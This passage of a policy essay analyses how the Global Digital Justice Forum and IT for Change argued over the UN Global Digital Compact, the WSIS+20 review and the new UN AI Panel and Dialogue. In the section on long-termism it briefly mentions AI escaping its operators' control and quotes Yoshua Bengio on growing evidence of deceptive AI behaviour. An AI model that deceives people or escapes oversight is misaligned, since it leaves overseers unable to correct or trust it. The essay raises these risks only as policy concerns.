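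### The Forum's rejoinder

The Forum answered the engineers on 15 August. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder to the Open Letter* describes IT for Change as the Forum's secretariat. The rejoinder agreed that the internet's technical community should take part in the Compact process, but dismissed the community's fear of a government takeover.

The Forum responded to the engineers' claim of success by saying that existing arrangements had allowed Big Tech to build "fiefdoms" on a once-open internet. Forum members expand on this in Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today* (2024). Richard Hill, president of the Association for Proper Internet Governance, points to worse cybersecurity, more disinformation and little progress on most of the priority recommendations that a UN working group made in 2005. These are real failures, but they do not show that governments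 would have done better.

The Forum defended the Compact against the charge of centralisation, calling it a much-needed agreement among states, which have a duty to guarantee people's full participation in the digital economy and society. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch wants Big Tech to have at least the responsibilities of a sweet manufacturer. He compares social media with chocolate eggs containing a toy, which the United States bans to protect children. Trade rules allow that ban, but governments that try to restrain technology companies face threats of legal action.

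The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The engineers' strongest examples are technical standards, while the Forum's are monopoly, labour and harm to users, which a standards body has no power to regulate. The Tunis Agenda separates the two by excluding day-to-day technical and operational matters from enhanced cooperation. But the engineers asked that "digital governance" as a whole remain consistent with the internet's multistakeholder practice, which extends their argument well beyond protocols. Gurumurthy and Chami answer that a method that makes decisions legitimate inside internet institutions does not automatically do so for every policy question. They are right about taxation and labour law. A rule on encryption is harder to classify, because it is public policy and also changes how the network works.

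On 19 August, Cerf and Carol Roach, who each chaired an advisory body of the Internet Governance Forum, wrote to the co-facilitators in support of Rev 3. Bot Populi calls this "backtracking" by Cerf, and it may have been, but the July letter concerned an earlier draft and Cerf was now writing in an official role.

The Forum's own tone changed almost as quickly. Bot Populi describes the rejoinder as "a vote of confidence" in the Compact. A week later, the Forum and IT for Change listed five failings in Rev 3, and on 28 August Gurumurthy and Chami attacked Rev 4 for, among other things, "laissez-faire multistakeholderism". In the collected comments, Chami had used the same phrase to criticize existing digital governance, and had hoped the Compact would offer a way out of it.

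One can want states to negotiate a digital agreement and still think the draft is bad, as Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa did in the collected comments. Gillwald accused the Compact of perpetuating myths about technological fixes but valued it as a place to work on the problems. The late-August essay, published less than four weeks before the summit, goes further and calls for starting over on data and AI governance. A delegate who had read the rejoinder could reasonably have asked whether the Forum's secretariat still wanted states to adopt the Compact in September.

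### What states adopted in 2024

The adopted Compact only makes requests about company conduct. States call on technology companies to respect human rights, check their products for harm and provide remedies in line with the Guiding Principles. They also ask companies to consult governments and others in developing accountability frameworks that include auditable public reports. A company that published misleading reports would face embarrassment at most, unless a national law already applied. States kept the principle on market power from Rev 1 but accepted no new duty to control their companies' conduct abroad.

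The internet's technical community did better. In the Rev 1 draft, states recognised a need to address internet governance "in a global manner", with all states and other stakeholders taking part. In the adopted text, they agreed that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. In *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024), CENTR, the association of European country-code domain registries, counted the Compact among the documents "reconfirming the multistakeholder model".

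Fears of centralisation persisted. States asked the Secretary-General to propose a technology office to coordinate work across the UN, which Komaitis called "centralisation at its best". The planned high-level review of the Compact looked suspiciously like the abandoned Digital Cooperation Forum, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site.

In the adopted wording, states promised to work with companies and other groups "within their respective roles and responsibilities", which does not give companies equal footing. The Forum quotes this WSIS phrase with approval but complains that nobody defined the roles. The lack of definition has not always hurt IT for Change. Gurumurthy and Chami feared that Big Tech would claim a place in the Compact's working group on data, but the group's non-state seats also gave Gurumurthy a way to join.

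### The argument moves to WSIS+20

In its October comments on the 2025 review of WSIS, the Forum asked states to define stakeholders' roles by issue and to recognise enhanced cooperation as a process distinct from the Internet Governance Forum. It wanted the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to follow up the Compact's work on data and AI as a standing item at its annual meeting. It also wanted human rights protection to extend beyond users to others, including workers in digital supply chains and communities near data centres.

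In December the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change jointly asked negotiators to restore the Tunis language on "multilateral, transparent, and democratic" management of the internet. They also protested that removing one paragraph had weakened the language on states' human rights obligations, and asked again for a commitment to address monopolies.

States adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) on 17 December 2025. It describes internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and does not restore the requested phrase. It reaffirms enhanced cooperation in general terms and mentions an earlier working group on it, but starts no new process. In the document, states also make the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body and ask it to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation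 of all stakeholders".

That last provision was a compromise. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some states wanted a governmental track at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), partly to answer the call for enhanced cooperation, while others feared this would weaken the meeting's multistakeholder character. Governments may now get their dialogue, but it would take place within the IGF and with companies present, whereas the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted enhanced cooperation kept separate from the IGF. CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that a coalition of technical organisations welcomed the outcome the next day.

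States again called on companies to apply the Guiding Principles, and singled out surveillance firms and social media platforms. The wording on concentrations of market power became slightly weaker. The Compact says inclusion "requires tackling" them, whereas the 2025 text says it "requires efforts to tackle" them.

Speaking for IT for Change at the adoption meeting, Chami asked for levies on technology companies to fund digital infrastructure, respect for every country's right to tax digital services from abroad, and a global mechanism to assess new technologies (IT for Change, 2025).

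IT for Change published the fullest assessment, also on Bot Populi, in its own name rather than the coalition's. It says there is no concrete method in the Compact for tackling corporate power and warns that vague promises may entrench that power. It had wanted a dedicated intergovernmental dialogue on data and AI supply chains, covering workers' rights, the environment and taxation. It was also disappointed with the outcome on financing. The Forum had proposed a global task force that would include member states and public finance experts, but states invited the International Telecommunication Union to set up an internal UN task force to study the gaps and report in 2027. IT for Change dismissed this as an attempt "to find out what we already know".

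It conceded that a UN close to "an existential crisis" might be unable to write lasting rules for the digital economy. It urged civil society to build a movement for digital justice, but governments would still have to agree in some forum on binding rules for multinational companies.

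## Artificial intelligence: the demands, the adopted provisions and what followed

In the AI chapter of its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum demanded that governments control AI much more tightly and that poorer countries have much more AI of their own.

### Rules for AI systems

The Forum started from the principle that no AI should be powerful enough to escape public oversight. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law for AI research and use in every sector. Under that principle, a government may restrict something that could do serious harm before scientists have proved the harm. For example, a company selling software that ranks welfare applicants would have to assess the risks to human rights before launch and again once offices were using it. The second assessment matters because software that passed its tests can still fail when applicants differ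 from those in the tests or when staff use it for a new purpose.

The chapter does not discuss the harm that precaution can do. A strict regulator might hold back a diagnostic tool from a district with no doctor, where patients are also at risk without it. The Forum does not say how much evidence of danger should justify a ban.

It also asked for binding common standards for the design and use of AI worldwide, although it wanted each country to write its own rules on data. An international minimum that countries could add to would reconcile the two positions, but the 2023 text doesn't propose one.

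Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of market access. The Forum wanted states to reject such clauses so that regulators could inspect foreign AI services. Access to the code would help with a conventional program, because an inspector could read the rule used to reject a loan application. The code of a modern AI model reveals much less, because the model's behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. An inspector would need to test the model itself, which the broader transparency laws the Forum also demanded might allow.

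The Forum proposed breaking up AI monopolies by separating the businesses that dominant companies combine, such as running a marketplace and selling data services. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so whether to require this would be largely up to the US and Chinese governments.

The Forum proposed that an independent national agency build a public AI system for moderating content, which all public and private digital media services would use. It asked for open standards and public deliberation, but a government that controlled the agency could still use the system to censor every platform in the country.

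### "An unhelpful long-termism"

The chapter opens with the complaint that "an unhelpful long-termism" guides the mapping of AI risks. Long-termism usually means giving great weight to effects on the distant future, though critics in AI debates often use the word for a preoccupation with disasters that far more capable systems might cause. The Forum blames long-termism for a discourse of "ethical AI" that cannot deal with "here-and-now damage" from concentrated power and inequality. This link is odd, since much work on ethical AI concerns bias in systems already in use.

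The same paragraph calls military misuse of AI "a real threat". The Forum wanted binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons and a global ban on non-human control of nuclear launches. It seems to have taken seriously the dangers that a government or company could cause with the technology it already has, and to have discounted those that depend on what future AI might be able to do, such as escaping its operators' control. It was not dismissing risks for being extreme or unprecedented, since a nuclear war started by computer error would be both.

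This order of priorities is defensible for a coalition whose members deal with people losing benefits and wages now. But it is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle, which is meant for serious harms that science cannot yet establish. If the principle applies to AI research in all sectors, it also applies to loss of control over AI.

The danger also looks less distant than it did in 2023. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the AI Panel that the Compact called for, on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". He added that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

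The Forum has moved closer to this view without saying so. In May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, as evidence for a precautionary approach. Two months later, the Forum co-wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which calls for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on social scoring and mass biometric surveillance. The Forum still complains that a "pro-industry approach" dominates debates on safety, but it is objecting to who leads the debate more than to its subject.

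The Compact could not have met the weapons demands, because states limited it to the non-military domain. The Global Digital Justice Forum instead raised them in the talks on the parent agreement, the Pact for the Future. In its *Virtual Consultation on the Pact for the Future* (2024), the Forum welcomed a commitment in Rev 1 of the Pact to conclude a binding instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons.

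### Imported models and public money

IT for Change's argument about capacity starts with how poorer countries get AI. In an April 2024 commentary for the South Centre, four of its staff objected that the Zero Draft's solution to the shortage of computing power was to apply existing models to local data. In August, writing on Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami made the same objection to Rev 4.

A health ministry that adapts an American model to its own patient records soon has a useful tool, and the April commentary accepts that this may be the pragmatic choice in the short run. But the supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. The ministry's engineers learn how to adjust a model but not how to build one, and the ministry has to buy again when a better version comes out.

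Models that anyone can download weaken this argument, since a supplier cannot take back a copy the ministry already holds. In July 2026 the Forum and the Global South Alliance, another civil society network, replied that even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports their statement alongside a RAND analysis in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms' websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. These figures exclude models that people run on their own machines, so they are a better guide to consumer habits than to what a ministry could use.

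Gurumurthy and Chami argue that private investment will not end this dependence, citing mobile internet as a precedent. They refer to 2023 research by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found that only 5 per cent of the world's population lacked mobile broadband coverage, while 38 per cent had coverage but did not use it. Between 2014 and 2020, the number of Africans who had coverage but did not use it rose even as networks spread. In 2023, a gigabyte of data still cost more than the UN target of 2 per cent of average monthly income in more than half of sub-Saharan African countries.

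The figures show that building a network does not make it affordable. They are weaker evidence against private investment, which helped to bring coverage to 95 per cent of people. Some of the African increase also comes from wider coverage, because a family that gets a signal but cannot pay for data moves from the uncovered group to the group that has coverage but does not use it. If price is the obstacle, subsidised data would help that family sooner than a public supercomputer would.

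The essay has a better example in translation. Meta announced a model for 200 languages, 54 of them African, but it had many quality problems in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. Two smaller organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, outperformed it in these languages, yet according to Gurumurthy and Chami, Meta's announcement drove investors away from local businesses. The two organisations had managed without Meta's resources, which suggests that steady funding for small teams may matter as much as access to very large computers.

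Gurumurthy and Chami want public money for both computing power and general-purpose models. They suggest an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory where governments share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. By 2026 the Forum had developed this suggestion into a network of AI research centres with a central hub. A particle accelerator stays useful for decades, but AI chips and models become outdated within a few years, so member governments would have to keep paying to replace them. The institution would be more likely to succeed if it worked on neglected languages and public services than if it competed with the largest companies.

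A Digital Development Tax would supply some of the money. In the Forum's 2023 version, dominant digital companies would have to contribute to a fund for public infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would also receive fees on domain name sales. Gurumurthy and Chami credit the idea to the UN Secretary-General and add a tax on financial transactions as another option. Neither text gives a rate or estimates revenue. The UN cannot tax companies, so governments would have to agree to collect the money and pass it on. A fee on domain names would probably also affect small businesses in the countries the fund is meant to help.

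They also want rich countries to keep an older promise by treating the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income as a minimum, with part of the aid reserved for digital infrastructure outside the market. In an article on Bot Populi after the Compact's adoption, they note that the main donor countries gave 0.37 per cent in 2023, about half the target.

### What it takes to make AI

Cheaper access to AI would not help the people who label its data. Gurumurthy and Chami criticised Rev 4 because its human rights commitments protected users but ignored these workers and the environmental damage from AI production. They listed data centres' greenhouse gas emissions and water use, hazardous waste from chip-making, and AI tools that help oil companies find more oil. Some technology companies promised to stop making such tools after a Greenpeace exposé in 2020, but Gurumurthy and Chami had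 little faith in such pledges.

It gives no figures for emissions or water, so a negotiator could not use it to compare AI with other industries. The labour complaint is easier to act on, because a government can set a minimum wage for data labelling without first measuring AI's global environmental footprint.

In the adopted text, states promised efforts to address the possible negative effects of digital technologies on jobs and the environment. This promise is too general to require anything of a company that hires data labellers through a contractor. The public computing centres IT for Change proposes would also need chips, water and electricity. The essay addresses this mainly through its interest in smaller models.

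### The adopted provisions

States made the two best-known AI promises in paragraph 56 of the Compact. They agreed to establish the AI Panel, a scientific body that would assess risks and opportunities, and to start the AI Dialogue, a regular discussion among governments and other groups. Elsewhere in the AI section, they called on standards bodies to develop compatible standards, promised to help with capacity-building, and asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing that took account of a proposed Global Fund on AI. IT for Change commented mostly on drafts of these provisions.

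| Adopted provision | IT for Change's view | Text it was judging |
|---|---|---|
| AI Panel | A "timely" early warning system | Zero Draft |
| AI Panel | No method for balancing competing interests when its terms are written | Rev 4 |
| AI Panel and AI Dialogue | Civil society should monitor both and press for human rights and data justice | Adopted text |
| AI standards | Listed among the main actions, with no separate verdict | Adopted text |
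| Capacity-building | Leaves countries adapting imported models | Zero Draft and Rev 4 |
| Voluntary finance | The Global Fund on AI needs new public money, for example from the Digital Development Tax | Adopted text |

IT for Change assesses the adopted AI provisions only briefly. In the October 2024 article, Gurumurthy and Chami say that the Compact "does not go all the way" in setting out the human rights basis for AI. Most of the passage is about what activists should do next, including campaigning for a Human Rights Council resolution on digital rights. They also connect familiar rights to particular rules. For example, they argue that decent work now requires transparency when software manages staff.

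Others thought the result was respectable in the circumstances. Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, quotes Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, who regretted the erosion of equity and of funding commitments beyond AI but called it "perhaps a triumph" that states had agreed on anything. In the same collection, the Finnish politician Timo Harakka called the Panel "urgent and necessary" and hoped it would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had done for climate policy. The states that objected to a voluntary agreement in the last weeks of negotiations seem unlikely to accept a compulsory tax or binding AI standards.

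### Designing the Panel and the Dialogue

Governments still had to decide how the two bodies would work. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, outside groups could send proposals from 1 to 21 February 2025. IT for Change responded jointly with APC, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa, none of which was on the Forum's 2023 membership list. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey* summarises their proposals, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, shows how far these were adopted.

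They wanted the Panel to be free of corporate influence, with strict conflict-of-interest rules and no "industry-backed" members. States created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The rules exclude UN staff but not company employees.

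The groups got less of what they wanted on the Panel's funding and powers. They had asked for funding that could not influence the Panel's work and would support equal participation. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, including for travel from developing countries, and requires donations to be public. It does not guarantee funding for that travel. The groups also wanted the Panel to make policy recommendations, whereas its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

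They did get a formal link between the two bodies, since the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue each year. Human rights became one of the Dialogue's seven subjects. The Dialogue meets alongside existing UN events, as they had asked, but states chose an AI summit in Geneva and a science and technology forum in New York rather than the Internet Governance Forum.

The groups had warned that governments might use superficial advisory bodies to delay regulation, and nothing in the resolution would prevent this. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, still considered the resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was rare. The comparison with the IPCC supports both views. IPCC reports do not prescribe policy either, and they became the shared evidence for climate treaties, but decades of those reports did not stop emissions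 from rising.

### The first AI Dialogue

In its May submission for the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Forum called for governments, among other outcomes, to replace voluntary safety commitments with binding standards, support the CERN-like network, and back moratoria on high-risk AI. It also wanted them to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries have duties but richer ones carry more of the burden. It asked for at least half of the rotating speaking time to go to non-governmental participants and for a civil society representative to contribute to the summary.

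The July joint statement with the Global South Alliance repeated much of this. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the two coalitions now had 45 and 26 member organisations. They claimed that a few American and Chinese companies controlled more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. They proposed a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, although such weapons fall outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate.

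The meeting had no power to grant some of these requests. The resolution provides for a summary by the two Co-Chairs, so even sympathetic participants could not have adopted a binding standard.

The Forum's argument about capacity gained support. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Co-Chairs saw emerging agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone". IT for Change had been saying this since the Zero Draft, but many others said it too. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries could become dependent on outside AI, including systems trained on their own national data. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also mentions calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, though such calls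 leave open who pays, which the tax was meant to settle.

Governments disagreed over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. The scholars thought access to technology was the only shared theme likely to produce commitments. The Group of 77's omission of human rights is awkward for the Forum, which treats development and human rights as one programme, because the group's governments are its natural allies on development.

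The procedural requests fared poorly. In their read-out, the Forum and four other coalitions welcomed the meeting as an important start but reported few opportunities for governments and other participants to engage directly, and insufficient representation of women and Indigenous Peoples. They asked organisers to confirm speakers explicitly, give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and help participants from developing countries get visas. They also wanted AI's environmental footprint to be a named priority at the next meeting.

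That meeting is due in New York in May 2027 and has a stronger mandate. Its Co-Chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Compact. During that review, states may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.
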